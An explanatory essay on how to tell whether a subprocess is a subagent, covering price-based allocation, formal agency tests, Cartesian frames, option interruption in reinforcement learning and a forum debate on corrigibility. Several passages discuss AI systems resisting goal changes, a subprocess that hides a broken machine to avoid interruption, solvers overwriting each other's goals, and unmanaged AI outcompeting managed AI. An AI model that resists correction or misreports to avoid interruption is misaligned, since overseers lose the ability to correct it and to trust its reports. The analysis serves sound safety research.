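One reply to the market proposal made the much stronger claim that any process that optimizes an allocation of scarce resources is equivalent to a set of utility-maximizing agents trading those resources in a free market. The commenter assumed that having more of a good is never worse and that nobody's demand for a good depends on who else has it. The two roasts satisfy both assumptions but have no clearing price, so the claim needs a further assumption, *convexity*.

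Prices exist that support every optimal allocation if the following conditions hold:

- Each solver's payoff depends only on its own allotment.
- Each payoff is *concave*, which means that an allotment halfway between two others is worth at least the average of their values, and likewise for other mixtures.
- The set of possible plans is convex, so any mixture of two possible plans is also possible.
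- Some plan meets the shared limits with room to spare. (This is a technical condition, and linear limits don't need it.)

The square-root payoffs are concave. The roasts' payoffs aren't, because 3 hours, halfway between 0 and 6, would have to be worth at least 6 points but is worth nothing. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if each roast needed 5 hours, a price of 2 would clear the market even though half a roast would still be worthless.

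The converse doesn't require convexity. If each solver chooses its best plan at some price and together they use exactly the available hours, the allocation is optimal. Any other allocation of the same hours would have the same total charge, so if its total payoff were higher, at least one solver would have chosen its part of that allocation instead.

The commenter also took "optimal" to mean *Pareto efficient*, which is a weaker standard than the restaurant's. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Giving all 10 hours to cake meets this standard, since the bread solver could gain only if the cake solver lost, but it earns the restaurant 25.3 points instead of 31.6. The internal market reaches the higher total because both solvers count payoffs in the restaurant's own points and neither can run out of money. The prices can't determine how many points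 an hour of bread is worth to the restaurant, so somebody has to work that out first.

### What answering prices requires

The bread solver seems to have some of what a subagent needs. It has its own objective, 6√x − λx, and it chooses among many possible amounts of baking. When the price changes, it chooses a different amount.

However, the formula x = 9/λ² does all of this, and so would a printed table of its values. If the parent knows both payoffs, it can also skip the prices and divide the hours in the ratio 9 to 16, which gives 3.6 and 6.4 directly. The theorem about prices concerns allocations, and the same allocation can come from a market of separate solvers or from one line of arithmetic, so the theorem can't establish that a planner contains traders.

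Whether a particular planner uses prices is a separate, factual question about how it works. In the version with the price loop, an engineer could send the bread solver a false price of 3 and watch it cut its baking to 1 hour. The planner that divides the hours by a fixed ratio has no price message to falsify. But finding a price message would only show that the solver is a separate part, and the card on the oven is a separate part too.

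A solver that was more like an agent might not take the price as given. Suppose the bread solver can predict how its requests will affect the price. If it asks for 2.8 hours instead of 3.6, the price falls to 1.49, and its payoff after charges rises from 5.69 to 5.87. The restaurant's total drops by about 0.12 points because bread gets too little oven time. This solver adapts to the consequences of its own actions more fully than the formula does, but it makes the market work worse. The commenter's internal market avoids the problem by assuming that no part of the mind hides information from the rest. The problem would also shrink with thousands of small solvers, since each would barely affect the price.

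### Whether a market is an agent

Even if a planner's parts were agents, the planner itself might not be. AI safety researchers have debated this question using markets as the test case. Skeptics say that a market made up of agents generally isn't itself an agent. Nobody can exploit a market by leading it through a circle of trades that leaves it poorer, but an agent in the full sense should also accept a sure gain, and a market may not.

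In one example, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms in a market that works like a committee deciding by unanimity, so either of them can block an offer. The first offer would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice rejects the first and Bob rejects the second, although accepting both would leave them with two more peppers in total and no fewer mushrooms.

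The defenders reply that competent traders wouldn't pass up the peppers. Alice and Bob would accept both offers, and then Alice would give Bob a pepper so that each came out one ahead. They could cooperate even without a way to pay each other. Suppose they know they will get one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob a dollar, and the other does the reverse. They can agree beforehand to accept whichever arrives.

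This reply works for traders who can make such agreements and share some idea of a fair split, which their separate preferences don't provide. The skeptics pointed out that organs such as the pancreas and the thalamus also share scarce energy but don't negotiate side deals. The defenders granted that many existing systems are better at avoiding exploitation than at collecting sure gains. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far very capable agents would go to close that gap, which the peppers example doesn't settle.

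A single planner that owned both stocks would accept the two offers without negotiating, because it counts only the total. The restaurant treats its oven-hours the same way, adding up bread and cake in the same points. It would do so whether its solvers were people, programs or instructions written on cards.

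## Formal tests for whether a part is an agent

Responding to prices doesn't show that a solver is an agent, but researchers have proposed several general definitions of agency that are precise enough to test. Most of them concern whole systems, such as robots and thermostats, but they can also apply to part of a planner.

### A causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would change it if customers became more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it blocks the water.

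The test uses a causal graph, which has a variable for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In one example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese.

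Each of these variables also has a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule connecting it to its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism of its choice is its decision rule. At present the mouse does best by going right. If it slipped the wrong way 75 percent of the time and could learn this, it would go left instead. Its decision rule therefore depends on the mechanism of something that happens after the decision, which is what Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent.

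Their procedure has four steps:

1. Vary one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, and draw an arrow from it to any variable that responds. Include the mechanism variables.
2. Check each arrow that runs from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V. Mark the arrow as *terminal* if V's rule still responds when W no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when V itself no longer affects anything.
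3. For each terminal arrow, label V a decision and W a utility, which is something the decision-maker values for its own sake.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

The arrow from the ice to the mouse's decision rule isn't terminal, because the mouse's position matters only as a means of getting the cheese. If position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, the mouse would ignore the ice. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct decisions, utilities and agents under several assumptions, including that agents choose the best policy available and become aware of each change.

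### Testing two cocoa-fetchers

Suppose a baker has two robots that fetch cocoa, and there are shops on Mill Street and Bridge Street. One robot follows a fixed route to Mill Street. The other normally goes there too, but it makes a new plan if the shop is closed. Which shop a robot goes to affects whether cocoa reaches the kitchen, which affects whether there is a chocolate cake.

An experimenter closes the Mill Street shop for good and gives both robots a week to discover the closure. The replanning robot starts going to Bridge Street, and the other robot keeps going to Mill Street. Only the replanning robot's decision rule responds to where it can get cocoa, so only that robot can qualify as an agent under this test.

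The experimenter can also test what the replanning robot values by having the baker switch permanently to lemon cake and telling the robot about the change. If the robot still changes its route whenever the cocoa moves, it values cocoa for its own sake. If it stops responding to where the cocoa is, it valued cocoa only as a means to the cake.

This result affects how many agents the procedure finds. The procedure counts a robot that values cocoa for its own sake as a separate agent from the baker, who values cake. But if the robot values only the cake, it has the same utility as the baker, so step 4 assigns its decisions and hers to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues found this problem in a model of a robot assisting a human. They consider the result incorrect, attribute it to the violation of one of their assumptions, and hope to fix it in future work. The limitation is serious here because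 Wentworth and Lorell's chefs also share a goal, the restaurant's success. The procedure can show that such a chef makes decisions but not that he is a separate agent.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find several agents within one system if they have different utilities. In *actor–critic* learning, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor uses these predictions to choose one. They model the actor as maximizing the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic as minimizing the squared error of that prediction. The procedure then identifies two agents. If the graph leaves out the critic, the procedure identifies a single agent that chooses actions to get reward.

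A backup instruction is also not enough to pass the test. Suppose a third robot carries a card with the instruction to go to whichever shop has a lit sign. When Mill Street is closed, this robot goes to Bridge Street, like the replanning robot. But if the shopkeepers start lighting their signs when they are closed, the robot with the card will go to the wrong shop every time, while the replanning robot will learn to go to the shop with the unlit sign. The robot with the card follows one fixed rule that covers two situations. The bread solver's formula, x = 9/λ², is a rule of this kind, because x changes with the price but the formula would stay the same if bread became more valuable.

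MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can contain an agent or not, depending on whether we label some of its variables as mechanisms. For example, if "which shop is open" is something the robot observes on each trip, going to the open shop is part of a fixed rule, but if it is a mechanism, the same behavior can look like a change of rule. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining repeated trials, in which an object-level change affects one trial and a mechanism change affects all of them. This helps with the robots, but someone still has to decide how long a shop must stay closed before the closure counts as a lasting change.

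### Whether the subprocess or its parent adapts

The fixed-route robot will also end up at Bridge Street if the baker reprograms it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a heater starts cooling the room. An existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known how the heater would work, they would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Likewise, a policy that has finished training and no longer learns generally isn't an agent, but the system that includes its training process is. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

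The creator of a subprocess is usually its parent process, so the experimenter has to control which of the two receives information about a change. If she tells the robot, while the baker is asleep, that Mill Street has closed, and the robot changes its route, then the robot adapted. If the route changes only after she tells the baker, then the baker was responsible for the adaptation.

An analyst who leaves the parent out of the graph can easily attribute the parent's adaptation to the subprocess. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. When the graph includes all three, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision. Without the blueprint, it labels the thermometer a decision, because the makers would have produced a different thermometer if people measured temperature on a different scale. Similarly,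 the fixed-route robot seems to decide where to go if the graph leaves out the route the baker gave it.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a definition of an agent that ignores how the system came about. A machine meets it if its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about a POMDP it is solving, which is a decision problem where the decision-maker can't observe the whole situation. However, even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal state influences the outside world, although it actually has no such influence.

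### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency by asking how best to predict what something will do. We can take the *physical stance* and work out its behavior from its construction and the laws of physics, or take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. The intentional stance works well for the replanning robot, because "it wants cocoa" predicts where it will go even after unexpected changes. For the fixed-route robot, "it goes to Mill Street" is a simpler and more accurate prediction.

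Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a probability. They call something a *device* if one describes it by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent if one describes it by what it optimizes. Treating the two descriptions as equally likely beforehand, they calculate

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over a list of possible agents, and M_device is the same average over a list of possible devices. In the experiments, each agent pursues a goal and takes one of the best actions for it with probability 1 − ε, where ε is unknown.

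Suppose each of the two fetcher robots makes ten trips. Mill Street is open for five of them and Bridge Street for the other five, and a lit sign shows which one is open. The device list contains every rule that gives, for each state of the signs, a probability of going to Mill Street. The agent list contains one goal, getting cocoa. Before the trips, all values of the unknown probabilities are equally likely.

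Each robot always responds the same way to the same signs. A device from the list matches a given robot's choices with probability 1/6 for each state of the signs, or 1/36 in total. An agent from the list chooses the open shop on all ten trips with probability 1/11, so the probability that the replanning robot is an agent is (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36), or about 0.77. The fixed-route robot chose the open shop on only five trips. An agent produces that exact sequence with probability 1/2,772, so the probability that this robot is an agent is about 0.013.

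The probability depends heavily on which goals are on the list. If "reach Mill Street" is also a possible goal and is as likely as "get cocoa", the probability is about 0.62 for both robots, because each achieves one of the goals every time. To exclude this result, one has to explain why reaching Mill Street is a less plausible goal.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the method classified it as a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It was also very probably an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a distant balloon that it could have reached in 36. When it headed toward one balloon and then switched to another, agents with a single goal explained the path worse than devices did, but agents that could occasionally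 change goals explained it much better. A subprocess can therefore still look like an agent if its parent changes its goal partway through, such as from buying cocoa to buying lemons.

Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does. It can wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, and it gives the robot with the card the same probability of being an agent as the replanning robot if both make the same trips. Orseau and colleagues may not see the second result as a mistake. They point out that the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo can play well by reacting to positions, without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is still a much simpler description of the network than a list of its weights. The two groups agree about how the network works but disagree about whether agency depends on which description is most useful or on how a system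 would respond to changes.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett, but they measure how strongly a system seems to pursue a particular goal. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single decision with n options, it is

MEG = max over π′ of E[log π′(D | S) − log(1/n)]

D is the system's choice, S is what it observes, and E is the average over its actual behavior. Each π′ is a policy that something pursuing the goal might follow, with one for every level of success, as random as that level allows. MEG therefore measures how much better one can predict the system by assuming it pursues the goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

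In their example, a mouse can smell whether the cheese is to the left or right. If it always goes toward the cheese, its MEG is log 2, or about 0.69. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, its MEG is 0.19, and if it chooses at random, its MEG is 0.

The robots have the same kind of choice. The replanning robot always goes to the open shop, so its MEG toward cocoa is 0.69. The fixed-route robot gets cocoa on half its trips, which is no better than flipping a coin, so its MEG is 0. The table compares the three tests, with cocoa as the only possible goal and the same ten trips for each robot.

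| Robot | Causal test | Probability of being an agent | MEG toward cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | Not an agent | 0.013 | 0 |
| Card about the signs | Not an agent | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Replanning | Agent | 0.77 | 0.69 |

If the goal is reaching Mill Street instead of getting cocoa, the fixed-route robot has a MEG of 0.69 and the other two have a MEG of 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. For example, any system that always responds the same way to the same situation has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions. They therefore treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and caution that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

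A low score can also mean that the task was easy. If both shops are always open, every robot has a MEG of 0 toward cocoa, because it would get cocoa whatever it chose. As MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, MEG toward the true reward fell. Consistent failure can also produce a high score. A robot that always went to the closed shop would have a MEG of 0.69, because it would be as unlikely to do that by accident as to always go to the open one.

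The MEG of a subprocess that takes orders depends on whether its goal can refer to those orders. Suppose the baker asks a robot for cocoa on half the days and lemons on the other half, and the robot always buys what she asks for. If the goal can depend only on what is in the robot's bag, the robot's MEG is 0, because it seems to choose at random. If the goal can also depend on her request, the MEG is 0.69.

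MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a robot's choices affect the cake only through the cocoa, its MEG toward cocoa is at least as high as its MEG toward cake. They call cocoa in this case a *pseudo-terminal goal*, because a robot that wants it for the cake behaves just like one that wants it for its own sake. The causal procedure can still distinguish these robots by changing the recipe. The theorem doesn't apply if buying cocoa affects the cake in other ways, such as by using up money needed for butter or leaving the oven cold. Inherited constraints matter in those cases, and a robot whose goal is the cake may have to give up a chance to buy cocoa.

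MEG also applies only to the conditions under which it is measured, so it won't distinguish the robot with the card from the replanning robot until the shopkeepers change how they use their signs. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under deliberate changes to those conditions, like those Kenton and colleagues use, might fix this.

### Frame-dependence

The answers so far have depended on choices about variables and goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of any measurement of agency. They start with four conditions from earlier philosophical work and argue that each requires a choice by the observer, which they call part of a *reference frame*. The robots illustrate all four:

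- An agent has a boundary. The replanning robot might include the map it consults, or the map might be part of its surroundings.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether the fixed-route robot is the source of its trips depends on whether the causal graph includes the baker's instructions.
- An agent has a goal. One can always find a goal that fits, just as a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees can have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
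- An agent adapts. The robot with the card adapts if any response to the signs counts, but not if its rule has to change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, though one option they mention is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains behavior.

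They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong for a subprocess. Asking whether the cocoa errand is a subagent already specifies a goal to test for. It also requires separating the subprocess from its parent, so a graph that leaves out the parent's instructions is a poor choice. Once people agree on the frame, they can settle the rest by experiment. People who disagree about whether something is a subagent should first check whether they are using the same frame.

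### What makes one agent part of another

A subagent also has to be part of a larger agent, and none of these tests defines that relation. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines it with a generalized decision table. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set A of options for an agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair of option and environment. Each row of the table is an option, and each column is an environment.

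Suppose the baker and her brother work as a team. He chooses a shop, she decides whether to turn on the oven, and neither knows which shop is open. The team has four options:

| Team's option | Mill Street open | Bridge Street open |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Street, oven on | Cocoa, hot oven | No cocoa, hot oven |
| Mill Street, oven off | Cocoa, cold oven | No cocoa, cold oven |
| Bridge Street, oven on | No cocoa, hot oven | Cocoa, hot oven |
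| Bridge Street, oven off | No cocoa, cold oven | Cocoa, cold oven |

A *multiplicative subagent* is like one member of a team. The brother controls only the choice of shop, so from his point of view his sister's decision is part of the environment:

| Brother's option | Mill Street open, oven on | Mill Street open, oven off | Bridge Street open, oven on | Bridge Street open, oven off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
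| Mill Street | Cocoa, hot oven | Cocoa, cold oven | No cocoa, hot oven | No cocoa, cold oven |
| Bridge Street | No cocoa, hot oven | No cocoa, cold oven | Cocoa, hot oven | Cocoa, cold oven |

Both tables contain the same eight combinations of choices and circumstances, but the oven has moved from the rows to the columns.

An *additive subagent* is what remains of an agent after it commits to fewer options. If the team promises to leave the oven off, it keeps two of its four rows, and the columns don't change:

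| Team's remaining option | Mill Street open | Bridge Street open |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Street, oven off | Cocoa, cold oven | No cocoa, cold oven |
| Bridge Street, oven off | No cocoa, cold oven | Cocoa, cold oven |

The general definition in Garrabrant's *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* covers both kinds. A translation between two agents' tables matches each option of the smaller agent with an option of the larger one, and each environment of the larger agent with an environment of the smaller one, so that matched choices always lead to the same world. The smaller agent is a subagent if every environment it could face has a match in at least one such translation. For example, when the oven is on, the brother's option "Mill Street" translates to the team's option "Mill Street, oven on". If he could also bring back vanilla from a third shop, that option would have no translation, so he would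 not be a subagent of this team.

The subagent relation can hold at several levels. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant who is a subagent of both a sales department and the whole corporation, but not of the finance department.

Frames also give a precise meaning to a part having its own choices. Garrabrant and colleagues treat rows with identical entries as the same option. If both shops are always open, the brother's two rows are identical and he has no real choice between them. He does have a choice if the worlds also record which shopkeeper gets the money. Whether a subprocess has choices therefore depends on how detailed the description of the world is.

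But a frame contains no goals. The tables above list outcomes without recording that the brother prefers cocoa to no cocoa. If the team commits to the single option "Mill Street, oven off", what remains still satisfies the definition of a subagent, although it has as little choice as the fixed-route robot. The definition can therefore show that a subprocess is part of a larger agent, but we need another test to show that it pursues a goal.

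### Splitting an agent into components

Sometimes no single component pursues the goal. An agent generally needs a goal, some knowledge of its situation, and the ability to plan and act, but different components can supply these. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the patient's wishes supply the goal and the doctor supplies everything else. When someone follows a route from a map program, the traveler chooses the destination, the program plans the route, and the traveler walks it.

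Suppose the baker leaves a note reading "cocoa" on the refrigerator, and a program passes the note on to other components. An online listing shows which shop is open, a map program finds a route there, and a wheeled cart follows the route. The note never changes by itself, the listing only provides facts, and the cart follows any route it is given.

The map program is the hardest part to classify because it finds a new route when a road closes. But it would find the same route even if the cart were broken and nobody could use it. It therefore fails the second step of Kenton and colleagues' test, which says an agent's rule should stop responding when its output no longer affects anything. Planning also doesn't require wanting the result, since a homeowner can work out how a burglar would break into her house without wanting anyone to do it. But in practice, a system trained to plan well might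 acquire aims of its own that distort its plans.

The components can pass the test together if the connecting program also watches for failures and requests new plans only when they would help get cocoa. If the Mill Street shop closes, the system goes to Bridge Street without the baker's help, even though its goal is still only a word on the refrigerator.

The baker's own errand may be even harder to separate from the rest of her. She uses the same memory, planning ability and legs to get cocoa as to get butter, so the equivalent of the note may be the only component that belongs to the cocoa errand alone.

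## How firmly a subprocess may hold its goal

Two candidate criteria for a subagent conflict. A useful subprocess drops its subgoal once its parent process no longer needs it, but we expect an agent to keep pursuing its goal despite obstacles. A process that pursues only its own goal would treat a change in its parent's plans as another obstacle.

In February 2026, a contributor to an AI safety forum illustrated the conflict with the example of a woman who wants caffeine. She settles on coffee and starts a subprocess to get it, but the coffee machine turns out to be broken, so she decides to have tea. A coffee subprocess that kept pushing her to walk to the coffee shop, or sabotaged her other plans to get her there, would do more harm than good. The contributor thought agents behave this way by default, because an agent predicts where its actions will lead and picks the ones that lead to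 its goal. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* makes a similar point about an AI system that wants paperclips. The system would resist changes to that goal because there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them.

### Managed and unmanaged subprocesses

The contributor called a process *unmanaged* if it can pursue its goal by any means it finds and nobody can change it without its consent. A *managed* process works within a domain its parent has defined and can't consider some possibilities. It loses influence if it acts against its parent's goals, and its parent can modify it without asking. On this view, much of what people mean by the difference between instrumental and terminal goals is the difference between managed and unmanaged ones. The difference is one of degree, though the contributor had the impression that cases cluster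 loosely toward the two ends.

A parent can manage a subprocess by confining it to a sandbox, requiring reports, installing an off-switch or punishing disobedience. The contributor expected minds to have developed general-purpose versions of these controls, because clashes between goals would have been disruptive without them. This is a guess, and one reader replied that the idea of a mind starting new subagents didn't seem neurologically plausible.

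Management also has drawbacks, according to the contributor, who had observed that closely managed subagents seemed weaker in surprisingly many ways. The contributor suggested that a manager who tries to block a few thoughts or actions usually blocks many more, so the subprocess fails too often to build complicated strategies out of simpler ones. For example, a baker who wants to stop her brother from spending the cocoa money on comics might forbid him to enter any shop that sells them. If the only open shop sells both comics and cocoa, he comes home without cocoa.

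The mechanism is plausible, but the contributor supported it only with personal observation and the common advice not to micromanage. The contributor used the same observation to support a much larger prediction, that unmanaged AI systems will tend to outmaneuver closely managed ones and so start a race to the bottom. Commenters gave reasons to expect exceptions. For example, someone forced to eat well may have more energy for everything else, so a restriction can increase what an agent can do. The contributor agreed, as long as the restriction fits what the agent wants, but thought that an agent that constantly chafed against it would lose more than it gained.

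The contributor suggests trust as an alternative to management. A parent can choose a subprocess that already values honesty, transparency and being open to correction, and then leave it alone. This avoids the drawbacks of control, but the parent has to be able to recognize those values, which is hard for a two-minute errand. Another commenter observed that many so-called managed processes aren't actively controlled either, and do their job because something selected them for it. A parent can select a process for its values or just for its reliability. A robot on a fixed route to the shop, for example, needs little supervision even though it has no values.

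The contributor used "agent" in Kenton and colleagues' sense, for a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A subprocess can meet that standard even if it sometimes gives up its goal. If the coffee machine is broken but the woman still wants coffee, a good coffee subprocess tries the shop, and if she switches to tea, it stops. It will do both if its goal is to get coffee only while she wants it. A subprocess with this goal is as persistent as one whose goal is simply "get coffee", except when the plan changes. The two criteria conflict only if an agent must keep its goal even when its parent's plan changes.

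### Interrupting an option

Reinforcement learning offers a precise version of a pursuit that the parent can cut short. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an *option* as a course of action with three components:

- an *initiation set*, which contains the situations in which the option can start
- a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action while the option is running
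- a *termination condition*, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation

An option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option terminates when the door is open. An option can also time out if its termination condition depends on how long it has been running.

A higher-level policy, μ, chooses an option, waits for it to terminate, and then chooses another. Sutton and colleagues point out that the planner doesn't have to wait. At every step it can compare Q(s, o) with V(s). Q(s, o) is the total reward it can expect from situation s if it lets option o finish and then returns to μ. V(s) is the total it can expect if it stops the option now and lets μ choose again. If Q(s, o) is less than V(s), the planner interrupts the option.

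Sutton and colleagues prove that, from any starting situation, a planner that interrupts in this way has at least as much expected total reward as one that lets every option finish. Its expected reward is strictly higher if there is any chance that it will reach a point where it interrupts. The proof starts with a single option. If the planner doesn't interrupt the option, nothing changes. If it does, its expected reward from that point on is V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o). So interrupting one option where the rule allows and then following the old policy does at least as well as never interrupting. The same argument applies to each later option.

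In the coffee example, say that each minute without a drink costs one point. The kitchen is 2 minutes away. The machine works 80 percent of the time, and coffee then takes 3 minutes. If the machine is broken, the coffee option continues to the coffee shop, which takes another 20 minutes. Tea takes 6 minutes from the kitchen. Standing in front of a broken machine, the planner has Q = −20 for continuing with coffee and V = −6 for choosing again, so it interrupts. The expected waiting times are:

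Without interruption: 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.4 minutes

With interruption: 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.6 minutes

A planner that couldn't interrupt the coffee errand would do better to make tea from the start, which takes 8 minutes. The errand is therefore worth starting only because the planner can abandon it.

Interruption can also help when an option is going well. Sutton and colleagues describe a program that has to cross an open space as quickly as possible using seven options, each of which heads straight for a different landmark. The program took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark on its route. When it could interrupt an option, it cut corners and took 474. The shortest route, which a planner could find only by working with individual steps, took 425. In another example, a program moves an object between two points, starting and ending at rest, using one option that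 stops halfway and a second that goes on to the end. It needs over 200 steps if it stops the object exactly at the halfway point, but 121 with interruption. The landmarks and the halfway point were only ways of making progress, so reaching them exactly wasted steps.

The theorem assumes that the planner's estimates are correct. If the coffee machine needs only 1 more minute to warm up, coffee will take 4 minutes in all. A planner that mistakenly thinks the machine is broken and switches to tea will lose 2 minutes. Sutton and colleagues also expect the comparison at each step to take little computation, which is reasonable for a program that already has the values stored. It is less reasonable for people, who deliberate slowly, so Bratman and colleagues designed a program that mostly leaves its existing plans alone.

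More importantly for subagents, the theorem assumes that the option's policy is fixed. A coffee subprocess that learned from experience and got a reward only when coffee arrived would lose that reward whenever it was interrupted. It could learn to avoid interruption, perhaps by not reporting that the machine is broken, and the planner would then make its comparison with bad information. Interruption has almost no downside when the subprocess can't adapt to it, but the guarantee weakens as the subprocess becomes more like an agent.

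Persistence alone proves little, because the coffee option that runs without interruption may only be following a fixed rule, like the robot with the card about lit signs.

### Copies of one solver

Wentworth has argued that any general intelligence must already contain subprocesses that let each other work. He made this argument in a May 2026 discussion with Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and studies how to make AI systems with brain-like designs safe. He reasoned that problems break down into subproblems, which break down further, so a natural design for a general-purpose mind is a solver that splits a problem up and passes the pieces to other copies of itself.

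A copy working on subgoal A might reach it sooner by overwriting the goal of a copy working on subgoal B, so that both work on A. But a mind whose solvers did this all the time couldn't solve complicated problems. Something must keep the solvers from hacking or manipulating each other, and Wentworth expects it to involve a kind of corrigibility. He concedes that the argument is frustrating because it implies that a solution exists without describing one. More speculatively, he guesses that there is one natural solution, which people may already use without understanding it.

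Byrnes restated the argument with an example. Someone has to leave in 10 minutes and wants to look nice, but her wool sweater is wet. The part of her mind working on drying it finds that the only way is to put it in the dryer on the highest heat. That would shrink the sweater and make her look terrible, so this part removes the conflict by deleting the goal of looking nice. People don't do this, and Byrnes took Wentworth to be asking why.

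Byrnes answered that the parts are less separate than they seem in the story. He compared planning to looking at a large painting. The eye can focus on only one area at a time, but the viewer interprets that area in the context of the rest and notices inconsistencies. A person thinking about the dryer still has looking nice in the back of her mind, and because that is the only thing she cares about here, it prevails when she weighs it against other considerations. On this account, one mind has shifted its focus, so there is no separate sweater-drying agent that has to be corrigible. Byrnes thought the obvious lesson for AI was that a system should keep its supervisor's preferences in the back of its mind and reject ideas that would offend the supervisor.

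Wentworth replied that deleting the goal of looking nice wouldn't help to dry the sweater. A solver working on the sweater would instead try to take over more of the mind's resources, such as attention. The goal of looking nice would still be there, but nothing would be working on it. People do get caught up in a subgoal, lose track of the goal it was for, and work on the subgoal in ways that don't help the original goal. The forum calls this failure *lost purposes*. Wentworth added that people looking closely at small areas of a complex painting also lose the context and miss inconsistencies.

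Byrnes granted that people sometimes lose sight of the larger goal, but argued that they usually recover by learning. He distinguished the process that decides what a person does now from the process that changes how they will decide in the future. The first makes mistakes. When someone who wanted to look nice later notices that she didn't, she feels bad, and the second process makes the same mistake less likely. He thought the system was imperfect but good enough, especially in familiar situations. An AI system would likewise notice when it had gone against its supervisor's preferences and do better next time.

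This reply works best for errors that a person can notice and survive. People learn to dry sweaters properly by ruining one or hearing about someone who did, but some mistakes leave no second chance. Byrnes expected a more knowledgeable system to foresee more and so make fewer mistakes to learn from. But his own post gives a reason to doubt that a supervisor's preferences are a strong enough constraint. He worries that an AI system with a strong goal and a weaker respect for social norms might reach the goal by gradually shifting the norms, without ever planning to. Similarly, the goal of looking nice restrains the sweater-drying plan only as long as the plan can't change what counts as looking nice.

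Wentworth argues convincingly that solvers must be kept from taking each other over, but he doesn't show that they must be corrigible. A program can sort a list by splitting it in half and calling a copy of itself on each half. The copies aren't designed to cooperate, but they don't interfere with each other because each can access only its own half. One commenter suggested that minds could work similarly. When a person plans a trip to the store, the problem she solves includes actions like turning left at the light, but not brainwashing herself to want only the store. The solver can't take over the rest of her mind because the problem it receives doesn't include any actions that would let it.

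This explanation runs into trouble when a plan has to take the mind itself into account. Another commenter pointed out that people trying to buy food readily plan around their own memory and attention. They consider setting a reminder or avoiding a distracting chat, but not making themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more. The commenter thought this difference needed explaining even if a mind works on only one subgoal at a time. Byrnes's account seems to explain it better than a restricted list of actions does, because a person who dislikes vomiting still dislikes it while thinking about groceries.

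### One goal at a time or several at once

Byrnes's picture of a shifting focus also came up in the discussion of managed agency, where commenters disagreed about whether the subagents in a human mind take turns or run at the same time. One commenter doubted that making dinner involves starting an agent-like process at all. To this commenter, it felt more like having a stack of goals, with at most one controlling behavior at any moment and a few others monitoring it for actions that would set them back too much. On this view, the same planning ability serves whichever goal is in control, and subagency in humans is mostly sequential.

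A commenter who had worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for a couple of decades agreed. Complex planning makes heavy use of the brain's global workspace, a set of tightly connected higher areas, and the brain can do only one piece of such planning at a time. Goals do compete in parallel, but in a simpler way, through the rewards a person has learned to associate with different actions. The commenter acknowledged that the evidence for this was all indirect, but said it was fairly consistent.

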